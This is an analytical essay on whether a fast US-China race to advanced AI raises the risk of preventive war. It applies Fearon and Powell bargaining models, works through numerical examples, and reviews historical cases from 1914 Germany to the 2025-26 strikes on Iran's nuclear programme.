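# Great-Power Instability and Preventive War Incentives in a Rapid Race to Advanced AI

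## The claim that faster AI means less exposure to other catastrophes

The exposure argument holds that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) should be built sooner because delay prolongs humanity's exposure to other catastrophes. Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen in any year, and proponents expect sufficiently capable AI to make such catastrophes less likely. One objection, drawn from the study of war, is that a race to build AI could itself make war between the United States and China more likely, since the winner might be able to dominate the loser. Both countries have nuclear weapons and are developing frontier AI.

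"Advanced AI" here covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which is far better than people at nearly all of them.

### The argument in four premises

Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. Nuclear war and other non-AI catastrophes carry some risk every year.
2. Advanced AI would lower that yearly risk.
3. If advanced AI arrives sooner, humanity therefore spends fewer years at the higher level of risk.
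4. The yearly risk before AI arrives does not depend on how fast people develop it.

Hardly anyone disputes that the yearly risk exists, and even a small one compounds. A risk of 1 per cent a year, for example, comes to nearly 10 per cent over a decade and about 63 per cent over a century. Opponents of racing accept this too. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) call the long-run failure of nuclear deterrence a statistical near-certainty.

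The claim that advanced AI would lower the risk is more of a hope, since nobody has a superintelligent system to observe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects that a superintelligence with the right goals could help governments coordinate to avoid war, warn them about the consequences of large decisions and counter new biological weapons. Rendall and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about racing but list similar benefits, suggesting that AI might monitor arms control agreements, reduce miscalculation and perhaps allow countries to make promises that they cannot later break. The two sides disagree mostly about the transition to advanced AI, and much less about what a well-behaved system could do afterward.

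Developing AI sooner means fewer dangerous years only if it is also put to use sooner, because the other dangers persist until then. Bostrom therefore counts both the time until AGI first becomes technically deployable and any deliberate pause after that as part of the wait. For many settings of his model, the best policy, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move fast through the first period and then pause briefly.

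However, most of the danger in Bostrom's own calculation comes from ageing and disease, not war. They account for most of the 170,000 deaths a day that the paper weighs against the risks of AI. The simplest version compares the average person's 40 remaining years of life with about 1,400 if superintelligence lowered everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Such a large gain makes haste look attractive even at high risk. Those numbers do not apply to someone who cares chiefly about whether civilisation survives, because ageing kills individuals without ending the species. That person has to base the case for speed on catastrophes alone, so the yearly chance of nuclear war matters much more.

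A version closer to that concern appears in economics. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) starts from the idea that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a period in which civilisation either secures its stability or perishes. According to Bostrom's summary of Aschenbrenner's earlier work, faster growth can shorten this period and raise the odds of long-run survival, even if it adds to the danger in the near term.

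The fourth premise, which people rarely state, is that the yearly risk of other catastrophes stays the same however fast AI is developed. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide when to have a dangerous operation, knowing that either the surgery or further waiting could be fatal. The comparison works because the disease runs the same course whenever the surgery is scheduled, but a rival government watches the launch date and can act on it. Formal versions of the argument tend to share the assumption. Bostrom describes a minimal model by Binder (2021) that weighs a steady background risk, unaffected by the decision to hurry, against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. In that model, the best moment to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk.

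Bostrom concedes that systems close to AGI could raise geopolitical stakes and urgency enough "to trigger major war", but he takes this as a reason to keep the pause short once such systems exist, because waiting is riskier in a more dangerous world. When one run of the model doubles the death rate from the moment AGI becomes available, from one in 40 a year to one in 20, the best pause becomes modestly shorter. This reasoning holds if the extra danger arrives with the capability and ends with deployment, but it fails if the rush itself frightens the rival, because shortening the pause would then increase the danger it was meant to avoid. The following sections test this fourth premise.

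### State risks and step risks

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) clarifies the disagreement by distinguishing state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it accumulates with the time spent there. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth over a century than over a decade. A step risk, also called a transition risk, comes from passing from one condition to another. People incur it once, and its size depends mainly on how they make the transition. Bostrom's example is a minefield, where running across twice as fast does not halve the danger.

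The exposure argument treats nuclear war as a state risk, one that accumulates over time as false alarms and confrontations recur. That has been a fair description for most of the nuclear age, but a race for a decisive lead could tie part of the risk to the transition to advanced AI itself. Suppose China's leaders came to believe that an American laboratory was months away from a system that would leave China defenceless. They would have to decide whether to attack, bargain or submit, whether the transition came in 2028 or 2035. An early transition might well be worse, because it would leave them less time to negotiate, protect their nuclear forces or find out what the American system can do.

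The risk of war during the transition to advanced AI counts against speed only to the extent that it grows with speed. If the risk is the same at every date and every pace, it applies equally to the slow and fast paths and doesn't change the comparison between them. A race that lasts for years may also be dangerous in itself, because tension builds for as long as it continues, and that would be a reason to finish early. The objection to speed therefore holds only if hurrying adds more danger of war than it removes by saving years.

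### Terms from the study of nuclear war

A state launches a preventive attack because it expects the balance of power to be worse for it later. A standard example is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before Iraq could use it to build a nuclear weapon. A preemptive attack is a response to the more immediate fear that the other side is about to attack. The usual example is Israel's strikes on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops had massed in Sinai, though historians still argue about what Egypt intended. The difference matters for AI because a state can have a motive for preventive attack without believing that its rival currently plans to fight. An AI programme with no weapons in it could provoke a preventive attack if the attacker expected it to give the rival enough power later.

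Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. An American missile submarine hidden at sea provides it, since the crew could still fire after an attack destroyed every missile silo on land. While both sides have this ability, neither can expect to start a nuclear war and escape ruin.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others and keep that position. There is no clear historical case. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and still could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union. A future country would have such an advantage if its AI could disable every rival's nuclear forces and stop anyone from rebuilding them.

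### The race between the United States and China in late 2026

The strongest AI systems open to the public in late 2026 are American: OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4. The best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese, and they trail the American systems by some months. No one knows what a lead of months would be worth in a confrontation. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted as easily as planes and missiles, and that existing tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same systems and disagree about who is ahead.

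Public statements about who is ahead already diverge in that way. President Donald Trump insists that the United States is "leading China, and all others". Asia Times (2026) reported that before Trump and President Xi Jinping met in September, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Such commentary is a poor guide to what Chinese officials believe in private.

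American officials have openly said they want to win. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Trump has since said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues, who cite these statements, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Even if they are right and the race is one-sided, a country that falls behind has a motive for a preventive attack if it fears what its rival will do with the lead.

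The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI, but so far only about a narrow part of the problem. Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit says the two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to establish a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which match almost word for word, except that the Chinese one keeps the term "AI". Neither quoted passage limits how fast either country may develop the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications,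 but says the summit fell short of any major breakthrough.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that nobody had made clear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the incident channel, or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The September talks did not slow the competition either. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release,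 according to the same report.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, includes Xi's call to keep AI under human control but no agreement on military use. It also includes Xi's warning that the United States should avoid "major setbacks" over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. Trump used the summit to oppose global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*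 (2026).

Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders showed real personal warmth, and they expect to meet again in Miami in December. Yet they met amid new friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to strain the détente. A working incident channel would help if an AI system ran out of control or one side mistook an accident for an attack. Keeping people in military decisions would help if it stopped machines from speeding up a crisis. Neither measure assures the country that is behind about how the country ahead will behave once its lead is large.

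### From a race to a war

The lack of that assurance is the most direct route to war. A country that expects to be much weaker in a few years may prefer to fight now, because its rival cannot bind itself to keep today's bargains once it is strong. This commitment problem can arise even when both sides would prefer peace. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war just to stop a nuclear-armed rival's ostensibly harmless research. But they add that either might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

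A narrower fear is that leaders might act because they believed they would soon lose the ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. They might believe, even wrongly, that AI would let a rival find their submarines and mobile missiles or shoot down whatever they launched in response. The race could also make an ordinary crisis harder to contain. The most likely place for one is Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status was a source of tension long before AI. Each side might think it would gain by striking first, and AI-driven warfare could leave less time to reconsider. Finally, a government might hack or sabotage a rival's data centres to slow its AI projects without going to war, but the rival could respond in kind, and the exchange could escalate to air or missile strikes.

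## Why an expected shift in power can lead to war

A country that expects to fall behind in AI has a reason to fight early, but it and its rival also have a reason to make a deal, because war would destroy things each of them values. If they can roughly foresee how a war would end, they could agree to that outcome in advance and avoid the destruction. To explain a war between sensible governments, one has to show what stopped them from making such a deal.

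*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) illustrates the puzzle with two players who must divide $100. They can agree on a split, or they can each pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less the $20), and neither should accept less. But any split that gives each player at least $31 leaves both better off than fighting.

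Making one player much stronger does not change this. With a 90 per cent chance of winning, the stronger player values a fight at $70 and the weaker one at minus $10, so both prefer any split that gives the stronger player more than $70. In general, if a state has a chance p of winning a prize worth 1, it will accept any share above p minus its own war cost, and its opponent will concede any share below p plus the opponent's war cost. The gap between those limits is the sum of the two war costs, so there is room for a deal unless war is free.

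Fearon's result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake and that they can divide whatever is in dispute. He thinks they usually can, because governments can add payments or link one issue to another. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that even an indivisible prize doesn't explain war. The two states could draw lots for it, with the same odds as in a war, and avoid the losses from fighting. But the loser of the draw would have no reason to hand over the prize.

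That leaves two explanations. The first is private information. Leaders know things about their own forces and resolve that their opponents do not, and they have reasons to bluff. If both players in the $100 game feel certain of winning, each expects $80 from a fight, so no split can satisfy both. Talking may not help, since a weak state would also claim to be strong, and a strong one might ruin its plan of attack by revealing it. The second is the commitment problem, which can cause war even when both sides are fully informed.

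### Promises that a rising state cannot keep

Suppose one state will soon be much stronger than it is today. To avoid an attack while it is still weak, it offers its rival generous terms for many years to come. But once it is stronger, it can demand a new division, and the rival will have to accept or fight a war it is by then less likely to win. The rival can foresee this, and the rising state can reliably hand over only what it controls before the shift. If that is worth less to the rival than fighting now, the rival attacks, even though both states would have preferred the generous terms if someone could have enforced them.

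In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later. Chinese leaders could be convinced that the United States had no plans to attack them and still fear the terms that an American government with far better AI could set on trade, technology or Taiwan.

Powell finds the same mechanism behind two other kinds of conflict. In the first, attacking first brings a military advantage. Fearon compares the two states to gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. No promise of peace holds if striking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined war costs, measured as shares of the prize. Powell argues that a state that waits gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause war by themselves.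 He thinks they are more likely to narrow the range of workable deals, making other disputes harder to settle.

In the second, the states are bargaining over something that is itself a source of military strength, such as a mountain pass. A state may refuse a concession it could otherwise accept because it expects the strengthened rival to demand more. Advanced AI chips seem to belong in this class, since a government that supplied them to calm a rival would also strengthen it. The danger comes from large shifts in the balance of power. Powell, drawing on other work by Fearon, shows that a series of small concessions need not end in war if each one changes the balance only slightly.

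In all these cases, bargaining fails when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the two sides would save by not fighting.

### A worked example

In a simple example, two states compete for a prize that yields 1 unit of benefit a year. Both value each year's benefits at 0.95 of the previous year's, so owning the prize for good is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20. A war settles ownership permanently. The rising state has a 0.3 chance of winning a war today, and that chance will grow to 0.6.

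For the declining state, a war today is worth 0.7 × 20 = 14, minus its war cost c. After the shift, a war will be worth only 0.4 × 20 = 8, minus c. If the declining state keeps the peace, it can receive at most the whole yield of 1 this year. From next year on, the rising state can push it down to whatever it could get by fighting then, or to nothing if fighting would be worse than giving up the prize. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.95 × (8 − c), or 1 if c is greater than 8.

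If the shift takes one year and c is 5, a war today is worth 9 to the declining state and a war next year is worth 3. Peace is then worth at most 1 + 0.95 × 3 = 3.85, so the declining state attacks. If c is 10, a war today is worth 4 and a war next year is worth less than nothing. Peace is then worth at most the 1 the state can get this year, so it also attacks. A war today is worth less than 1 only when c exceeds 13.

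If the same shift is spread evenly over ten years, the rising state's chance of winning next year will be 0.33, so war then will be worth 0.67 × 20 − c, or 13.4 − c, to the declining state. Peace is worth at most 1 + 0.95 × (13.4 − c), or 13.73 − 0.95c. This is less than the 14 − c from attacking now only if 0.05c is less than 0.27, which means a war cost below 5.4. Fearon's general formula gives the same threshold. The threshold drops by 0.6 each year, so the motive is strongest at the outset, and a state that doesn't attack then has no reason to attack later.

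If the shift takes thirty years, the rising state gains only 0.01 a year. For the declining state, a war next year will be worth 13.8 − c, and peace this year is worth up to 14.11 − 0.95c. That is more than the 14 − c it would get from war now, whatever the war costs, because one year's yield is enough to make up for one year's decline. With these numbers, the motive for preventive war disappears once the shift takes about 19 years.

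The example follows Fearon in giving the rising state all the bargaining power. Powell's condition is more favourable to peace because the rising state can promise its rival everything except what it could win by fighting. With a one-year shift, the rising state would expect 12 minus its own war cost from fighting next year, so it can promise its rival 8 plus that cost. The declining state then attacks only if its own war cost plus 0.95 times the rising state's is less than 5.4. With a ten-year shift, the limit falls to 0.27.

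| Years the shift takes | Rising state's chance of winning next year | Fearon: attack if own war cost is below | Powell: attack if own war cost plus 0.95 × rival's is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 13 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 13 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 5.4 | 0.27 |
| 15 | 0.32 | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 0.31 | never | never |

Speed can matter a great deal, because the same total shift leads to an attack or to peace depending on how much of it happens before the two sides can next bargain or fight. In Powell's version, every extra year helps, but in Fearon's, stretching the shift from one year to six changes nothing, because the declining state is already comparing a war with a single year's yield.

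The size of the shift also matters. If the shift would make the rising state certain to win, which is close to what a decisive strategic advantage means, Fearon's threshold would be 13 for any transition of up to 14 years, so slowing the transition from two years to ten would not change it. Under the same assumption, Powell's threshold for a one-year shift would rise from 5.4 to 13.

If the cost of war, c, is above 14, the declining state would do better to give up the whole prize than to fight for it, however fast its position is eroding. A nuclear war could easily cost that much. In Fearon's version, when c is below 13, the speed of the shift determines whether the state attacks, and the lower the cost, the slower the shift must be to keep the peace. At a cost of 10, the state attacks if the shift takes one year but not if it takes ten. At a cost of 3, it attacks in both cases, but not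 if the shift takes fifteen years.

Nuclear weapons do not necessarily rule out preventive attack, because the decision depends on the cost the attacker expects, and an attack might not lead to nuclear war. Suppose a nuclear war would cost 100, five times the value of the prize, and a limited attack has a 10 per cent chance of starting one. The expected cost of that attack is about 10, which is below the threshold of 13 for a one-year shift. A limited attack may also fail to settle anything, which would make it less attractive. Fearon also measures war costs against the value of what is at stake. If the prize yielded 2 a year instead of 1, the threshold would double to 26. A government that believed its survival was at stake would accept a far costlier war, though not one that was certain to destroy it anyway.

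Powell argues separately that a state that can deter its rival only by spending heavily on its forces may come to prefer removing the threat by war rather than paying for deterrence indefinitely. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. At the example's discount rate, an extra 0.2 a year on defence adds up to 4, a fifth of the value of the prize. A long AI race that required spending on that scale would create this motive for war, and finishing the race early would help reduce it.

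### When nobody can see the shift clearly

In Fearon's model, the shift in power happens without either government choosing it, much as one economy outgrows another. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which governments do choose. If a rival can observe that choice perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace holds. If the investment might stay hidden, a government may be tempted to complete it in secret and present its rival with a fait accompli. Because the rival knows this, it may attack without conclusive evidence that an investment is under way.

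AI falls somewhere between these two cases. A large data centre is hard to hide, but its owner can keep secret what the models inside it can do, and the same machines serve civilian and military purposes. Even perfect visibility would not deter a build-up unless the threat to attack were believable. In the worked example, a rival whose war cost was above 13 would not attack even if it could see the whole programme, so the shift in power would go ahead peacefully.

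*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) models a different kind of uncertainty, in which everyone knows that the programme exists but not when it will succeed. If success is probably decades away, even an enormous shift in power is not enough to cause a war, because the threatened state has little reason to accept the losses of fighting one.

As a rough illustration, suppose the whole shift from 0.3 to 0.6 in the worked example arrives at once, with a chance q of arriving in any given year. If the declining state's war cost is 5, a war is worth 9 to it before the shift and 3 after. Waiting a year is worth at most 1 + 0.95 × (9 − 6q), or 9.55 − 5.7q. This falls below 9 once q passes about 10 per cent, and the state then prefers war. With a war cost of 10, the threshold rises to about 21 per cent.

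Bas and Coe also assume that the chance of success grows as the programme advances. The threatened state then tends to wait, which postpones the losses of war but risks letting the programme succeed first. It attacks when success looks close enough that this risk outweighs the benefit of delay. With luck, the programme may succeed before that point, and the threatened state will regret having waited. The state running the programme therefore has a reason to hide its progress even from a rival that knows the programme exists, since a rival that could follow every step would know exactly when to strike.

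*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a threatened state that sees its rival's efforts and progress only imperfectly. An attack in this model is a response to intelligence that the rival's programme is near success, and such intelligence can be late or wrong. This leads to surprise successes, crises over suspected progress, and possibly "mistaken" preventive wars against programmes that were not about to succeed.

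Faster research raises the yearly chance of success, which brings forward the moment when a rival would attack. But a very fast programme might also go from seeming far from success to finished before the rival noticed or decided whether to attack. A government hoping for this would want to both hurry and hide, and would run the greatest risk if its rival found out halfway through.

Bas and Coe's 2012 model also covers the current situation with AGI, in which neither side has the technology. War can break out even then, depending on the average shift in power that each state expects, given the chances that it succeeds first, that its rival does, or that both succeed together. If the two have equal chances and would gain equally, the expected shift is zero. War becomes more likely as the odds become more lopsided, and also if the states expect a war once either has the technology. This last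 point qualifies Fearon's claim that a declining state fears a bad peace and not a future attack. When power could shift in either direction, a state can reasonably fear both. On this reasoning, a close race gives less cause for early attack than one in which a single country is pulling away. Bas and Coe add that states usually cannot forecast the next technology well, which makes war at this stage less likely.

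The same logic explains the timing of negotiations. In further work on nuclear programmes, Bas and Coe find that a deal to stop a programme is most likely either early, while it is rudimentary, or late, when it appears close to success. The late deal has to be more generous, and the threat of immediate conflict enforces it. A state that expects the late deal will therefore turn down the early one. If AI followed the same pattern, governments might put off serious bargaining until late in the race, and a fast race would leave them little time for it.

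### Where the model fits AI badly

The example assumes that both states know the date and size of the shift, but with AI they know neither. Forecasts of AGI differ by years or decades, and no general staff can calculate how a given model would change its chance of winning a war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest 2026) applies the commitment problem to AI and lists several things a rival of the United States might doubt: that AI can deliver a decisive strategic advantage at all, that the United States is on course to get one, and that an American government would use it to threaten other countries' survival. A rival that gave each of these an even chance and treated them as independent would put the probability of all three at one in eight.

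Doubts of this kind weaken the motive for war, and so does the possibility that an American lead would be temporary. They don't eliminate the risk, because governments act on what they believe. As Patell and Guest note, a rival might take extreme action to stop an advantage that was never technically possible. Uncertainty also means that the two sides can't work out in advance, as they can in the simple model, whether a shift is slow enough to be safe.

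Fearon assumes that motives are fixed and known to everyone, and shows that war can still happen. Patell and Guest argue that motives may change as power grows, since governments turn over and leaders who come within reach of dominance may start to want it. Even a sincere American promise would then be less reassuring to a rival than in Fearon's model. Promises backed by financial penalties would also become less reliable, because a penalty that looks severe today might look trivial if AI made the economy grow enormously. Such growth would do little to secure peace in advance, since most of the new wealth would arrive after the shift in power, when the promise to share it would be hardest to trust.

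The assumption that war settles ownership permanently probably fits AI worst. Bombing a rival's data centres would destroy expensive equipment, but surviving engineers would still know how to build AI systems, and the programme might resume within a few years. At the example's discount rate, holding the prize for five years is worth about 4.5, compared with 20 for holding it permanently. An attack that only delays the rival is therefore much less tempting than the basic model suggests, unless the attacker expects to use the delay to catch up or reach a settlement.

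The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, but private companies do most of the frontier research in the United States. A rival may not care whether the research is private. Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese military researchers saw the work of Google DeepMind, a private AI laboratory, as an extension of American state power. Private control could still make bargaining harder, because a government that wanted to promise restraint would need to be able to restrain the companies. Powell adds that leaders who expect a successful war to help them stay in office may choose war even when a deal would be better for their country.

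In the model, the attacker is whichever state expects to lose ground. Before anyone has AGI, that may be the country that is behind. Once one country has it, that country stands to lose its advantage when others catch up, and in Bas and Coe's model the holder attacks. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) considers the probability of preventive war over AGI low in absolute terms, but judges that a country is more likely to start one to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

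## When states attacked a rising rival and when they held back

Germany's decision for war in 1914 is the usual example of a great power fighting early because it expected to fall behind. Its leaders feared Russia's growth more than its existing strength. Russia had a far larger population and fast-growing industry, and it was due to complete a new army programme in 1917. New railways, built partly with French loans, would let its troops mobilise faster, which would ruin a German war plan that relied on beating France before Russia was ready. According to a later account by the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, the army's chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, urged a preventive war that spring, while Germany could still win one.

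After a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austrian throne in June 1914, Germany promised to back Austria-Hungary against Serbia even if Russia intervened. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, Russia mobilised, and Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, later admitted that the war had been, in a certain sense, preventive.

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland draws on such cases to argue that the states that start major wars are militarily strong but expect a deep decline that they cannot reverse. In his account, when there are several great powers, a declining state must be clearly stronger than each of the others before it attacks, because a long war against one would leave it exposed to the rest. When there are only two, it may attack even if it is no stronger than its rival, since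 it has only one opponent to beat. If Copeland is right, a race between two great powers is in this respect more dangerous than Europe was in 1914.

Copeland also argues that German leaders wanted a general war in July 1914 and managed the crisis so that Russia would take the blame. This is hard to reconcile with *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), in which the historian Christopher Clark spreads responsibility across several capitals. Clark finds that German leaders expected the war to stay local because they thought Russia would not fight before it had finished rearming. If Russia did fight, they reasoned, it must have wanted war anyway, and it was better for Germany to fight sooner than later. In Clark's account, fear of Russia's growth made German leaders careless about the risk of a general war, but they did not set out to start one. An expected loss of power can therefore contribute to a war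 that nobody planned as a preventive one.

### The United States and the Soviet bomb

American officials knew their monopoly on atomic bombs would not last. The historian Gian Gentile found that the idea of preventive war became widespread after the Second World War, although leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a national ideal. They also had practical reasons for doubt. The historian David Holloway describes a May 1949 report to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which found that even dropping atomic bombs on seventy cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

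The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), the historian Marc Trachtenberg shows that American officials went on discussing preventive war for several years, sometimes at a high level. The United States still had a large advantage to lose. In June 1950 it had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to deliver them, while Soviet bombers could reach American cities only on one-way missions. In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war to secure peace, and the government disowned the speech. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs proposed considering a deliberate war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a real danger. The army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, objected that this would betray the country's principles. By the end of that year President Eisenhower's administration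 had formally rejected preventive war.

Trachtenberg argues that the changing balance affected American decisions even though no attack came. American leaders avoided widening the Korean War in early 1951 partly because they thought the country wasn't ready for a larger war, and they became more willing to escalate once rearmament took effect.

The end of the American nuclear monopoly in 1949 is the closest precedent for the situation that worries Burdette and Demelash most, in which a country attacks to preserve a monopoly on AGI. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union, but that is only mildly reassuring, because the bombs of 1949 could not have won a war quickly. A country with a decisive strategic advantage would not have that reason to hold back.

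### China's programme in 1963 and 1964

American officials studied a preventive attack much more concretely as China neared its first nuclear test. Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstruct the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. President Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be intolerable and expected it to be America's main antagonist by the late 1960s. Officials also worried that other Asian governments would move closer to Beijing or build bombs of their own.

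In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to make China accept a nuclear test ban. The options included sabotage or invasion by Chinese Nationalist forces from Taiwan, a naval blockade, conventional air attacks and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But the acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, called overt force unrealistic. Even if China signed under pressure, nothing guaranteed that it would keep its word. The Chiefs thought Soviet cooperation might decide whether air strikes led to escalation or to a quick Chinese retreat. American officials approached Moscow about joint action in 1963 and in September 1964, but the Soviets turned them down both times.

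Meanwhile Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, was undermining the case for attacking China's nuclear sites. His 1963 study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not alter the balance of military power in Asia. China's leaders would probably stay cautious, because American forces could strike China but China could not strike back at the United States. A second study, in April 1964, found that destroying the sites completely would take too many bomber sorties. A 100-man Nationalist sabotage team could do great damage but could not destroy them completely either. The United States might not know about every site, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases and then rebuild underground. A successful attack would delay the Chinese program by perhaps four or five years.

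On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided it would be better to let China test a nuclear bomb than to attack alone and unprovoked, and Johnson agreed the same day. He was also campaigning for election on a peace platform. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October.

American intelligence had been badly wrong about the programme. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which had produced its first satisfactory weapons material in January. Analysts had assumed that the bomb would use plutonium, and Robert Johnson had said the Lanzhou plant might be impossible to complete. Analysts also mistook a site at Baotou for a plutonium reactor, and as late as August they did not expect a test before the end of the year. A raid that spring could have started a war with China without stopping the test.

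George Rathjens, an arms control official, disputed Johnson's analysis. He argued that even a small Chinese arsenal mattered, because losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar loss would hurt China. Burr and Richelson side with restraint, since China did not turn on its neighbours once it had the bomb. But good analysis reached the president almost by luck. Kennedy, who was keener to act than his successor, probably never saw the first study and died before Johnson finished the second.

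### Israel's raids and the attacks on Iran

Israel has twice bombed a reactor in peacetime to stop another country from getting nuclear weapons. In June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor. Prime Minister Menachem Begin had feared that Saddam Hussein would build several bombs and use them to destroy Israel. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that each programme depended on a single main site and that neither country was on the verge of building a bomb. Israel had first asked President George W. Bush to attack the Syrian reactor. Bush thought the mission would be easy but declined because bombing a sovereign country without warning or a stated justification would cause "severe blowback".

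The results of the 1981 raid are less clear. France stopped helping Iraq's nuclear programme, but a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center links the attack to a more determined Iraqi effort to build a weapon. In the 1991 Gulf War, some Iraqi nuclear sites escaped American bombing partly because the United States did not know about them.

Iran's nuclear programme was larger and more dispersed. Israel began bombing it on 13 June 2025, the United States soon joined, and in 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The attackers argued that Iran was getting too close to being able to make a weapon (Murphy, 2026, *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*). When the bombing began, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still had access to Iran's declared sites, and the agency had no credible indication of a coordinated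 weapons programme. It estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, enough for ten bombs if enriched further.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that key sites were badly damaged but that Iran might still have enough material for up to ten bombs. In October, the seventh month of fighting, Vice President JD Vance said that Iran would have to make a "meaningful" cut in its enrichment capacity to end the war.

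By mid-November Iran had not readmitted inspectors to any of the sites bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA was increasingly worried about a plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never let the agency inspect. International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) reported that President Trump saw no need for a nuclear deal and that Iranian officials refused to send their enriched uranium abroad. The attacks wrecked much of Iran's equipment, but outsiders now know less about what Iran has than they did before the bombing.

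### What predicts an attack

The most systematic evidence comes from *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010), which covers the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. Serious consideration includes a leader authorising an attack that never took place or asking another government to help with one. A state was more likely to attack or seriously consider it if it had a history of violent conflict with the target, if the target's government was highly autocratic, or if the two countries had opposed foreign policy interests.

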